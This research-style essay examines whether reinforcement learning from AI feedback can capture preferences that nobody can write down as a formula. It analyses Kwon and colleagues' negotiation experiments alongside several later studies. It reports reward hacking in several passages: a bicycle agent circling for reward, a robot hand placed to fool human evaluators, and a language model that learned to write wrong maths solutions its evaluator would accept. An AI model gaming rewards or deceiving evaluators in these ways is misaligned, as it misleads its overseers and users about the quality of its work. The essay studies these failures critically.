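# Can reinforcement learning from AI feedback capture hard-to-specify human preferences when no ground-truth reward exists?

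## Rewards written by people, rewards supplied by AI, and what they are checked against

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI model judges the behaviour of the system being trained, and its judgements serve as the reward that training tries to increase. Researchers use it partly to save the cost of human judgements and partly for tasks in which people know what they want but cannot write it down as a formula. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023) uses salary negotiation as an example. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want her software negotiating agent to be stubborn, while a new hire hoping for a good relationship with the company may want a more "versatile" one. The new hire could probably recognise versatile bargaining in a transcript, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and it is much harder to write a rule that assigns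 a number to every possible negotiation.

### Reinforcement learning and the reward problem

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, and the record of what it did in one run, or part of a run, is a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

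E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Language models fit the same scheme. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the user's prompt as the situation and the model's whole response as the action, so a run is often a single exchange. The learning algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so an AI model can supply it instead of people.

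Somebody or something has to supply the reward, and for many goals it is hard to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't obvious which function would identify a well-scrambled egg. Kwon and colleagues point out that rewards that balance several aims are even harder to specify, and a reward that suits one user has to be rewritten for the next. Learning the reward from labelled examples avoids having to write a formula, but capturing one person's preferences takes a great many examples.

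A small error in a reward can produce very wrong behaviour. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards a goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles near its starting point, collecting reward each time it turned towards the goal. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy reward (one that stands in for what someone wants) without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

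*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r* − r̃, where r* is the true objective, which nobody observes, and r̃ is the proxy. Here r* is what developers want, which may differ from what users want. Early in training, the proxy and the true objective tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs that hardly appeared in the data behind the proxy, and there the proxy can keep rising while the true objective falls. A proxy may therefore look accurate on ordinary behaviour but fail on the behaviour that training produces. Joar Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that if a proxy and a true reward rank policies differently, and the agent may adopt any policy, including randomised ones, then some gain on the proxy comes with a loss on the true reward, unless one of the two rewards is constant.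 In practice, the concern is how far a training run moves the policy towards outputs on which the proxy and the true reward diverge.

### Three forms of AI-supplied reward

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents can acquire reusable skills, describes several ways to get a reward from a large pretrained model. Three are relevant here, and they differ in whether the model produces a score, a preference or a program.

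The simplest method uses the model as an AI judge, and its verdict on the agent's behaviour becomes the reward. Kwon and colleagues build the judge's prompt from a description of the task, the user's description of the objective or a few examples of it, an account of what the agent just did, and a question about whether this behaviour meets the objective. A small hand-written program converts the answer to 1 for yes or 0 for no, the agent updates its policy on that number, and the cycle repeats. The user writes the description or examples only once, before training begins. An AI judge can also assess images. Klissarov and colleagues mention work in which the model receives a sequence of images and must say whether the agent has placed a cactus to the left of a sofa.

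Klissarov and colleagues observe that a yes-or-no judgment may mark success reliably and still fail to rank a state among better and worse alternatives. One current remedy is a rubric, a written list of criteria the judge uses to score each output, so that the reward has several parts that a person can read and correct. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats the quality of the rubric and the exploitation of its weaknesses in training as problems in their own right.

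An AI judge can also compare. It receives two trajectories, or two responses to the same prompt, and picks the better one. A list of such choices is not yet a reward, because the agent needs a number for every state it reaches, including states that no comparison covered. A separate network, the reward model, supplies those numbers. Researchers usually fit it to the recorded choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

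P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The reward model outputs the scores r(a) and r(b) for the two candidates. For a clip with many steps, the score is the sum over the steps. If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the judge should pick a in roughly 73 of 100 comparisons. Training fits the scores to the judge's recorded choices by adjusting the network to minimize the total penalty over all recorded pairs. With the scores above, a recorded choice of a adds a penalty of −log 0.73, about 0.31, and a recorded choice of b adds about 1.31. Christiano and colleagues liken the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

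The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of a reward, as Liu and colleagues note. A reward model can rank a bad negotiation above a worse one without indicating that both were bad. The formula also treats a judge's inconsistency as noise. Christiano and colleagues made a further allowance for human error by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. Random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, does not, and the reward model will reproduce it as if it were part of the objective.

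The last form has the AI model write the reward function as a program, which runs alongside the environment and returns a reward for every state. Training the agent then requires no queries to the AI model and no separate reward model. However, the program can use only quantities that the environment makes available as data, such as positions and speeds, so this form suits simulators better than dealings with people. Klissarov and colleagues describe one such system, Eureka. Its language model receives parts of the simulator's source code and a description of a task, such as spinning a pen to a target orientation, and proposes a batch of reward programs. Eureka fully trains an agent with each program, keeps the most promising programs, and returns them to the language model with statistics from the training runs to generate a new batch. Picking the most promising programs requires a fitness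 metric, a number for how well the trained agent did the task. Someone has to write that metric too, so the problem of having no formula for the desired behavior can recur at this step.

### Feedback from people and feedback from AI

Reward models came before AI judges. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task, showed them pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A reward model learned from the answers while the agent trained on the reward model and generated new clips. This method became reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard stage in training language models. It typically needs tens of thousands of labels, which are its main expense.

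In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with AI labels, kept human labels for helpfulness, and gave the method its name, "RL from AI Feedback". The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests without becoming evasive. For the reinforcement learning stage, they had the assistant write two responses to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. A language model then answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better according to a principle from a short written list, the "constitution". The answers went into the training data of a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeded as it would with human labels. In the broader sense, AI feedback includes any judgement by an AI model that is used to reward another system in training, whether it is a preference,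 a score or a piece of reward code.

Bai and colleagues gave reasons beyond cost. People can read and debate a list of about ten principles, but nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. A developer can also change the objective by editing the list, without collecting new human labels. They acknowledged that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes, that automated supervision might obscure how decisions are made, and that their case for it assumed the supervising model stays aligned with the intended goals.

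Human feedback and AI feedback differ less than their names suggest. Bai and colleagues point out that, under human feedback, the reward during training already comes from an AI model, one fitted to people's choices. The two methods differ in whether people or an AI make those choices. Wang and colleagues describe the reward from human feedback as a compression of human values, and the reward from AI feedback as a compression of another model's approximation of those values, including that model's blind spots. That is a reason to expect some loss, but human judges have blind spots too. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a robot trained with human feedback to grasp objects had learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to the evaluators to be grasping. How much AI feedback loses relative to human feedback has to be measured by experiment, and the result depends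 on what the experimenter takes as the right answer.

### What experiments measure and what users want

An experiment on AI feedback usually involves three things that are easy to confuse. The AI-supplied reward is what the agent trains on. The user objective is what the person wants, whether or not anyone can state it. The ground-truth reward is the one the researchers treat as correct for the experiment, usually a formula they wrote themselves.

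Kwon and colleagues give the reason for the third. In practice nobody has access to users' true reward functions, so for most of their experiments they constructed some, and they used them only to evaluate the results. They define a negotiator as versatile if it never makes the same proposal twice. That definition is sensible and easy to check, but an agent that made ten different insulting offers would also satisfy it, and it would badly serve the new hire who wanted to get on with the company.

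Such experiments measure how far the AI-supplied reward is from the ground-truth reward, but users care about how far it is from their own objective. Suppose an AI judge's yes-or-no verdicts match the researchers' formula in 95 of 100 negotiations, and the formula matches the user's own view in 70. The judge then matches the user in between 65 and 75, depending on whether its five departures from the formula fall where the formula was right or wrong. An experiment that doesn't include the user's view can measure only the judge's agreement with the formula. If all five departures fall where the formula was wrong, the experiment counts five correct verdicts as mistakes. A judge that copied the formula perfectly would then score higher in the experiment but match the user in 70 negotiations instead of 75.

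There are still good reasons to test against known rewards. A known reward gives an exact, repeatable number with little effort, and a method that cannot recover an objective the researchers know would deserve little trust with one they do not. Christiano and colleagues measured how much reward the agent obtained when they knew the reward function. When there was none, they had a person judge how well the behaviour fitted a goal stated in ordinary language, and they remarked that "this is the situation where our approach would be practically useful". Generalising from the first case to the second runs into a selection problem, because researchers can only test against a known reward if they can write the objective down, which excludes the objectives that nobody can specify. Success in these tests shows that an AI judge can follow a concept with a sharp boundary, but it is weaker evidence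 that the judge can follow "versatile" in the sense the new hire had in mind.

Researchers have used four kinds of reference in place of the user objective. A formula they write themselves is the cheapest and most exact, but it is only as good as their interpretation of the word it defines. A game's built-in score requires no new formula, but the game's designers chose what it counts, and a player may want something else. Paid raters can assess qualities that no formula covers, such as how good a summary is, but they do so on someone else's behalf and under instructions. Bai and colleagues, for example, told their crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the reference partly reflected the researchers' own view. A few studies have users do the rating themselves. In a pilot study (a small first test with human participants) by Kwon and colleagues, ten people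 chose a negotiating style and then rated the agents. Live users of a deployed chatbot are far more numerous and have purposes of their own, but a click of approval records their immediate reaction to a reply, which may differ from whether it helped them.

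## Agents tested against objectives the researchers wrote themselves

Kwon and colleagues tested their AI judge on three tasks: a one-shot game about splitting money, a set of two-player games from economics textbooks, and a longer negotiation over books, hats and balls. They wrote the correct reward for each task as an exact rule, so they could count how often the judge was right and how often the agents it trained behaved as intended. Both counts were well above the baselines'. Whether users would have been equally satisfied depends on how closely each rule matches the objective it stands for, and the rules for negotiating styles match only loosely.

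### The judge, the baselines and two kinds of accuracy

The judge was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and its prompt had the four parts described earlier. In the negotiation task, the user's part was three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no verdict and a one-sentence reason, and the closing question took the form "Is Alice a versatile negotiator?" In rare cases, the reply contained neither "Yes" nor "No" and so gave no reward of 1 or 0. The researchers skipped those negotiations in training and left them out of their accuracy figures.

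They report two figures for each task. Labelling accuracy is how often the judge's reward matches the ground-truth reward during training. Agent accuracy is how often the finished agent's behaviour satisfies the ground-truth reward. The two can differ because an agent may learn the right behaviour from unreliable labels or fail to learn it from mostly correct ones.

Kwon and colleagues compared the judge with a supervised baseline, a small neural network trained on the same labelled examples that appeared in the judge's prompt. The network received the examples as structured data, which made the problem easier, but it could not use the written reasons. They also trained an oracle agent directly on the ground-truth reward to find out how well the learning algorithm could do with perfect labels. The textbook games involved no examples, so the baseline there was the same judge with no objective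 in its prompt.

### Three tasks with exact answers

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, here the agent, accepts or rejects the split. If the agent rejects it, neither player gets anything. A purely self-interested player would accept any offer above zero, but behavioural economists have found that people turn down offers they consider unfair. Kwon and colleagues wrote rules for five such people. One rejects any offer below 30 percent of the sum, and another rejects any offer below 60 percent. Two reject unfair offers below $10 and $100 respectively, and the last rejects everything except an equal split.

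Given ten labelled splits, the judge and the supervised baseline did about equally well, since a single cut-off is easy to find from ten examples. Given one split and a short explanation, the judge stayed accurate, while the baseline trained on the same split did not. When the researchers removed the explanation, the judge's labelling accuracy dropped by 32 percent on average and the agents' accuracy by 29 percent.

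The textbook games are known as matrix games. Each of two players has two options, so there are four possible outcomes, and each outcome pays both players some amount. The researchers used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Battle of the Sexes, and had the agent pick one of the four outcomes. They defined four objectives:

- Total welfare: the two payoffs have the highest possible sum.
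- Equality: both players receive the same payoff.
- Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls: the worse-off player receives as much as possible.
- Pareto-optimality: neither player could get more without the other getting less.

Kwon and colleagues gave the judge a list of the four outcomes and asked it to pick those that met the objective. They had it define the objective first and then reason step by step. Its definitions were correct for three of the four objectives and partly correct for the fourth, Rawlsian fairness.

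The negotiation task, DealOrNoDeal, is longer. The agent, Alice, and a fixed partner, Bob, have to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each item has a private value for each of them, and neither can earn more than 10 points. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. They do not chat in ordinary language but exchange five kinds of move (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end). The ground-truth rewards cover four negotiating styles:

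- Versatile: Alice does not make the same proposal more than once.
- Push-over: Alice gets fewer points than Bob.
- Competitive: Alice gets more points than Bob.
- Stubborn: Alice repeatedly makes the same proposal.

The table gives the averages Kwon and colleagues report for each task, across all its objectives and three training runs. "Baseline" means the supervised network in the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal, and the judge without an objective in the matrix games.

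| Task | Labelling accuracy, judge | Labelling accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, judge | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, oracle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In DealOrNoDeal, the judge's agents came within four points of the oracle agent. Results varied across styles and runs by 0.33 and 0.27 either side of the two averages, so a four-point difference is too small to rank the two. The oracle agent also fell well short of 1.00, partly because agents trained on the competitive rule ended more negotiations without a deal, which left both sides with no points and so did not count as Alice beating Bob. The supervised baseline needed hundreds more examples to label as accurately as the judge did from three.

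### Why weak labels trained good agents

In the matrix games, agents trained on labels that were only 61 percent accurate were themselves 88 percent accurate. Most of the gap comes from how the researchers scored the labels. Several outcomes can satisfy the same objective. A judge loses marks if it names only some of them, and scores zero for that game if it names even one wrong outcome. But an agent only has to find one correct outcome and stick to it.

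A judge can miss some correct outcomes without making the agent less accurate, as the version of Chicken in the researchers' prompts shows. The game's four outcomes give the players payoffs of 2 and 2, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 0 and 0. The first three each total 4, so all three maximise total welfare. If the judge names only the 2-and-2 outcome, it misses two of the three correct answers, but an agent rewarded only for that outcome will learn to choose it every time and will be perfectly accurate. Rewarding the 0-and-0 outcome by mistake is more harmful, because the agent may settle there. In the actual experiment, the agents were fully accurate for total welfare and equality and 75 percent accurate for the other two objectives, which averages out at the reported 88 percent.

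Agents can also succeed by luck, because many outcomes count as correct. In this version of Chicken, an agent picking outcomes at random would satisfy total welfare and Pareto-optimality 75 percent of the time each, equality 50 percent and Rawlsian fairness 25 percent, for an average of 56 percent. Agents trained by the judge with no objective in its prompt satisfied the objectives 54 percent of the time across the four games, although the labels they were trained on were only 19 percent accurate.

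The 61 percent may also understate the quality of the labels these agents learned from. Kwon and colleagues tested the judge on the games as usually presented and again with the payoffs shuffled among the outcomes. Giving the judge an objective raised its accuracy by 48 points on the usual games and 36 on the shuffled ones. Those gains average 42 points, the gap between 0.61 and 0.19, so 0.61 appears to pool both versions, while the agents' results by objective come from the usual games alone. The researchers suspect that the judge did worse on the shuffled games because GPT-3's training data included the usual ones, which would mean that part of its success was recall.

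The supervised baseline for the versatile style had the opposite problem, answering "no" 96 percent of the time. By the formula, about 70 percent of the negotiations in its training run were not versatile, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 70 percent of the time. The baseline's labelling accuracy was therefore close to the AI judge's. But an agent that almost never receives a reward cannot learn which behaviour to repeat, and the baseline's agent ended up much less accurate than the judge's. Labelling accuracy is a poor guide to whether a reward is fit to train on, unless one also knows which cases the judge gets wrong.

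### How much depended on the wording

An ordinary user would not write prompts as carefully as a researcher, so Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt for the stubborn style, one part at a time. The original prompt gave a labelling accuracy of 0.97. Replacing "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare word "froward" lowered the average to 0.91. Using different example negotiations, including sets in which all three had the same label, gave 0.93. Accuracy fell most when they changed the explanations, averaging 0.79 across two other sets that a user might plausibly have given, one better than the other, and a prompt with no explanations. Every variation still beat the supervised baseline, which scored 0.58.

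This test covered only stubbornness, which, as the researchers defined it, is one of the easier styles to spot in a transcript. The test is good evidence that the choice of keyword matters little for that style. It also suggests that a user's success would depend heavily on how well they can explain a verdict, which people find hard when the objective is vague.

All of these figures come from a GPT-3 model that is now several generations old, so the table should not be taken as an estimate of what AI judges can do today. Judges built on later models would probably label more accurately. The one comparison Kwon and colleagues made between models points the same way, since labelling accuracy was 15 percent lower on average and agent accuracy 49 percent lower with the much smaller GPT-2 as judge. But a stronger judge would not improve the choice of reference, such as defining versatility as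 "never repeats a proposal".

### Would a user call it versatile?

The formula counts a negotiator as versatile if she never repeats a proposal. Suppose Alice demands the hat and four balls, then the hat and three, then the hat and two, then the hat and one. She passes, though most people would call this haggling, and some would call it stubborn, since she concedes one ball at a time and never gives up the hat. Now suppose she tries four quite different packages, notices that Bob came closest to accepting the second, and proposes it again. She fails, though arguably a versatile negotiator should do this. She would also pass if she made one proposal and stopped.

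Four example negotiations from Kwon and colleagues' trained agents show how this can happen. All four start with the same items and values. Alice values the hat at 7 points, each of the three balls at 1 and the book at nothing. Bob values the hat at 7, the book at 3 and the balls at nothing. The versatile agent, playing Alice, first asks for the book and the hat, worth 7 points to her. Bob asks for the hat. She then proposes to take the book and two balls, worth 2 points to her, and Bob agrees and gets 7.

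No proposal occurs twice, so the negotiation is a complete success by the versatile formula. It also succeeds by the push-over formula, because Alice got fewer points than Bob. But the deal was poor for both of them, because Alice took a book that was worthless to her and worth 3 points to Bob, and left him a ball that only she valued. The agent trained to be a push-over did better from the same position. It took all three balls and let Bob have the hat and the book, scoring 3 points to Bob's 10. The new hire who wanted to get on with the company would presumably have preferred that outcome on every count. This negotiation was unusually lopsided, and on average the versatile agents finished almost level with Bob. But the ground-truth reward can't be used to tell a good negotiation of this kind from a bad one.

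The stubborn agent's example ends worse. It repeatedly asks for the hat and one ball, then for the hat alone. Bob then walks away, and both get nothing. Across all its negotiations, the agent reached a deal 82 percent of the time. The formula for stubbornness doesn't account for the other 18 percent, which would matter a lot to a working mother who wanted a stubborn agent because she needs a livable wage.

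Even the textbook concepts may not capture what a user wants. In the version of Chicken above, the outcome in which both players get 0 satisfies equality as fully as the one in which both get 2, but someone who asks for equal treatment is unlikely to be indifferent between them. In the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues argue for using examples because a user may struggle to name an exact percentage, such as 32.4, but the people they simulated have exact cut-offs. A real person would probably reject an offer of 31 percent on some days and accept 29 percent on others, and the experiment does not test how well a judge would handle such inconsistency.

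The judge may still have agreed with users, but the experiment doesn't show how often. In DealOrNoDeal the judge matched the formula in about 90 percent of cases. Nobody measured how often the formula matches what users think. If, for example, it does so in 80 percent of cases, then out of 100 negotiations the formula is wrong in 20 and the judge differs from it in 10. Judge and user agree in 90 negotiations if all 10 of those are among the 20 the formula gets wrong, and in 70 if none are. If the judge's differences from the formula are unrelated to the formula's mistakes, judge and user agree in 100 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 74 negotiations.

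More generally, suppose the judge agrees with the formula at rate a and the formula agrees with the user at rate b. If a + b is at least 1, the judge agrees with the user at a rate between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|.

A judge that relies on the everyday meaning of "versatile" would tend to disagree with the formula on unusual cases, such as the ball-by-ball retreat, and would end up near the top of the range. A judge that loses track of long transcripts would make mistakes more or less anywhere and end up near 74. Both would score 90 percent in the experiment. Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that an AI model does, and they treat how well the two match as a key question. Labelling accuracy against a formula helps answer that question only to the extent that the formula matches people's judgements.

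### Where the formulas entered the design

Kwon and colleagues state that they used the true rewards only to evaluate their method. This is right in that the judge's agents never trained on those rewards, but the reward formulas also influenced the prompts in three places.

For the matrix games, the researchers adjusted the wording of the prompt on Battle of the Sexes until it gave accurate results, then kept its structure for all four games. This required knowing the right answers, which a user wouldn't have for an objective that nobody can write down. The tuning probably had a modest effect on the averages, which include Battle of the Sexes, because the other three games played no part in it.

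The formulas also influenced the choice of examples. The researchers drew the three DealOrNoDeal examples at random, but made sure that they did not all have the same ground-truth label. This use of the formulas is easier to defend, because someone who can recognize versatile bargaining can pick out one negotiation that shows it and one that does not, as the ten participants in the researchers' pilot study did.

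The explanations are the most serious case. Kwon and colleagues write that their Ultimatum Game prompts do not explicitly mention the user's objective. Yet the explanation they print for a $10 game reads "P2 receives $0.22 < $3 so P2 should reject this offer", where $3 is the 30 percent cut-off. In DealOrNoDeal, they gave the judge examples without definitions, but their explanation for a stubborn negotiation is that Alice "repeatedly suggested the same proposal", which is almost word for word their definition of stubborn. Their figure illustrating versatility includes the explanation "because she suggested different proposals".

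A user who can write the $3 explanation has already specified the reward and could type the cut-off into a program. This also helps explain why a single example was enough for the judge in the Ultimatum Game and why accuracy fell so sharply without the explanation. The results mainly show that GPT-3 could take a rule stated in one sentence and apply it to new cases. This is useful because it spares users from programming and works for rules about transcripts, which are tedious to code. But such rules are quite different from the case that motivated the work, where the new hire might explain a verdict by writing that Alice stayed friendly and found something Bob cared about. The experiments did not include explanations of that sort because no formula was available for testing them.

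### The same practice in 2026

Better judges have not made the problem of the reference go away, as two papers from 2026 show in different ways. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained a controller for the traffic lights at a simulated crossroads. Traffic lights involve a trade-off between letting vehicles through quickly and keeping emissions down. The usual solution is a weighted sum,

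r = αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂

where r₁ rewards the number of vehicles that get through, r₂ concerns the carbon they emit, and α sets the balance. Finding a good α takes trial and error, and the researchers wanted an AI judge to make it unnecessary.

Their judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. It read text descriptions of two stretches of traffic, which included the number of vehicles that had passed and the grams of carbon emitted, and assessed each stretch on each goal. It then answered 1 or 2 for the better stretch, or 0 if it was unsure. A reward model learned from these choices as described earlier. One training run used about 20,000 choices, at a cost of 10 to 20 US cents. The judge answered 0 in 44 percent of cases, which the researchers discarded.

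Zhao and colleagues instructed the judge to improve environmental impact "while preserving or only marginally reducing throughput". They call this the user specification, but they wrote it themselves, and no driver, resident or city engineer took part. They measured throughput and carbon emissions in the simulator. They report that the resulting controller did better than controllers trained on throughput alone or emissions alone. The controller trained on the weighted sum did better still, with similar throughput and emissions of about 60 grams per second, compared with about 65. For that weighted sum, they had tried nine values of α and picked 0.7 after watching the simulated traffic and comparing throughput, emissions, speeds and queues.

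It is unclear whether the five grams are a shortfall or reflect a slightly different view of what "marginally" allows, because the instruction gives no number. Imagine one controller that cuts emissions by 5 percent and lets through 1 percent fewer vehicles, and another that cuts them by 15 percent and lets through 4 percent fewer. Both fit the instruction, and different values of α would favour one or the other. Someone who drives through the junction every morning and someone who lives next to it might well choose differently. The experiment supports the claim that a cheap AI judge can find a sensible compromise without anyone tuning weights, but it cannot show that a particular user wanted that compromise. The weighted sum cannot show this either, because the researchers chose its balance themselves.

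Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changing the instructions changed behaviour, using equal traffic from all directions. With no priority in the prompt, the two directions got nearly equal shares of the throughput. When they told the judge to prioritise north–south traffic because of buses, that direction's share rose to 58 percent. It was 77 percent when they told the judge to ensure high throughput there because of possible emergency vehicles. This is decent evidence that users could steer such a system by rewording the instruction. Both changes were in the right direction, but the paper doesn't show whether 58 percent is too much or too little for the buses.

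The other paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), returns to tasks with definite answers. It presents a method for training language models when correct answers are expensive or unavailable. A model writes a solution, and an evaluator, which can be the same model, answers a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to "Yes". A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, so training favours solutions that make the evaluator more confident in answering "Yes". With several questions or evaluators, the reward is a weighted sum of the logarithms, and the researchers choose the weights. The model writes six solutions to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

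Rentschler and Roberts tested this first on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A model with four billion parameters, acting as its own evaluator, improved from roughly 30 percent accuracy to over 90 percent. It did about as well as an otherwise identical model whose reward came from the answer key. This is an impressive result for a reward that used no labels. But anyone who asks a maths question wants the right number, so the reference answer differs little from what the user wants, which makes GSM8K a poor test for preferences that are hard to specify.

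When the researchers trained the model for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write solutions that the evaluator would accept. Some repeated the final answer, and others described it as the only logical conclusion. In one example, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery. The model gives an answer of 12 before doing any working, totals the order at $18, and then writes that 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. The correct answer is 3. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found patterns that most of them would accept.

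The researchers could see this happening because they had the correct answers. On a task without them, they could have tracked only the reward, which was still rising. Both of their remedies also need correct answers. Stopping early works if someone is tracking true accuracy, and the other remedy was to show the evaluator the correct answer for some of the training problems. Accuracy held steady when 10 percent of the problems included the answer and slipped only slightly when 1 percent did. That is encouraging for tasks where someone can supply a few trusted answers, but a style such as "versatile" has no correct answer to show the evaluator, only the judgments of the person who asked for it.

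Rentschler and Roberts then moved to a setting they describe as more open, where labels are not directly available. They wanted models to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicts common knowledge, and they added questions about whether the text supported the answer. However, they trained on eight reading-comprehension datasets, all with reference answers, and half of the reward came from exactly matching those answers. In one of the evaluator prompts they print, they include the correct answer and ask whether the model's answer matches it.

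On a separate benchmark of texts with counterfactual content, accuracy was 61.8 percent with the exact-match reward alone and 70.4 percent with the extra questions, so what the model learned from the questions evidently carried over to new material. On the training collections, however, adding the questions lowered average accuracy from 62.1 to 57.0 percent, and on one collection, which requires reasoning with numbers, the model did worse than before any training. The researchers recommend the method as a complement to verifiable rewards. They did not train a model on meta-evaluation alone in this setting, and in every experiment they had reference answers or a character count to check the results against.

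## A ten-person pilot study of negotiation agents

The pilot study is the only part of Kwon and colleagues' paper in which the people who asked for a behaviour also judged whether they got it.

### How the study worked

Each of the ten participants could choose one of the four styles from the main experiments (versatile, push-over, competitive or stubborn) or make up their own. They did not know how the researchers had defined those styles. They read ten sample negotiations by an agent that had learned only to win points and had no particular style. They picked three of these: one in which Alice showed their chosen style, one in which she did not, and a third of either kind. For each, they marked yes or no for whether Alice had shown the style and wrote a short explanation.

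The researchers put the three examples in the AI judge's prompt and trained an agent on the judge's verdicts. For each user, they also trained a second agent with the yes and no labels swapped. Both agents took part in ten test negotiations. For each negotiation, the user rated how well each agent matched the chosen style, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

Agents trained on the users' own labels averaged 3.72, and those trained on the flipped labels averaged 1.56. Kwon and colleagues report p < 0.001, meaning that if the labels made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such studies.

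Four users wanted an accommodating agent, with styles such as polite, push-over, considerate and compromising. Four wanted a tougher one, with styles such as stubborn, competitive and ambitious. The other two chose "versatile". If at least one user wanted each style named in the paper, five or six users chose from the list and the rest invented their own.

### What the ratings establish

The labels steered the agents in a direction that users recognised. The two agents' prompts contained the same three negotiations, and the deliberate difference between them was the labels. Users steered the agents without writing a formula or seeing anyone else's definition, so this result is more relevant to hard-to-specify objectives than high labelling accuracy is.

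The comparison was easy to pass, though, because a user who asked for a considerate negotiator was comparing it with one rewarded for being inconsiderate. The 2.16-point gap combines the benefit of the right labels with the harm of the wrong ones, and the study can't separate them. The agent that produced the sample negotiations would have been a natural third candidate. The right labels would have gained only half a point over having no style if users had rated that agent 3.2, but 1.7 points if they had rated it 2.0.

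Kwon and colleagues also did not test an agent whose judge received only the name of the style. GPT-3 had already learned roughly what "stubborn" means, so the word alone might have produced much of the 3.72. This matters because the new hire may not mean the usual thing by "versatile", and her examples are supposed to convey the difference.

Eight of the ten users wanted either a soft or a tough agent. For all eight, an agent that had learned only to give away more points, or fewer, could have beaten its opposite without learning the difference between "considerate" and "push-over". A stricter test, which would need no further training, would have the user who wanted a considerate agent also rate the one trained for the user who wanted a push-over, without knowing which was which. The setting also limited what users could ask for. The negotiators exchanged coded moves instead of sentences,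 so Alice could be polite only through what she offered and how she responded to Bob's offers.

The average rating of 3.72 is also well short of 5. The paper reports a spread of 1.2, and if that is the standard deviation of the individual ratings, some users must have given a 1 or 2, because ratings of only 3, 4 and 5 with that average would have a smaller standard deviation. The judge may have misread those users' examples, or the agents may have failed to learn from accurate verdicts. Some people also rarely give a 5 to anything. Asking users to rate the sample negotiation they had picked as a good example of their style would have shown how high their ratings could go.

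### The comparison the paper leaves out

For the five or six users who chose a listed style, the study had both the user's verdict and a researcher's formula for the same negotiations, which the main experiments lacked. If a user chose "versatile" and labelled three negotiations, for example, a program could check whether Alice repeated a proposal in any of them, and so whether the user's labels agree with the formula. Kwon and colleagues do not report this comparison.

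The users' examples, three each, would have given 15 to 18 labels to check. The later ratings give 100 to 120, because each of these users rated 20 negotiations. The later ratings are also a better test, because users picked their three examples for being clear, and agreement on those would probably be higher than on ordinary negotiations. Even a rough result would have helped estimate how often the formula agrees with the user, which is the number missing from the previous section.

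Such gaps can be large even when the rule looks less debatable than "never repeats a proposal". In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers dealing with an AI agent. The 165 tasks came from τ-bench, a widely used test of such agents. Its rule is that the agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the expected state. The participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this rule to be successes, and 33 percent of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes.

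Some of the disagreement may be due to participants' mistakes, since a customer in a chat window can't see the database. Later audits also found faults in the benchmark, and the participants were acting out needs that were not their own. Still, a developer who trained an agent on this rule would reward many conversations that left the customer dissatisfied.

### How much ten people can show

Kwon and colleagues do not name the statistical test behind their p-value. The choice matters because the 200 ratings came from only ten people. One user's ten ratings of an agent are likely to resemble each other, since they share a rater, a style and a training run. The usual correction is

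effective number of ratings = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

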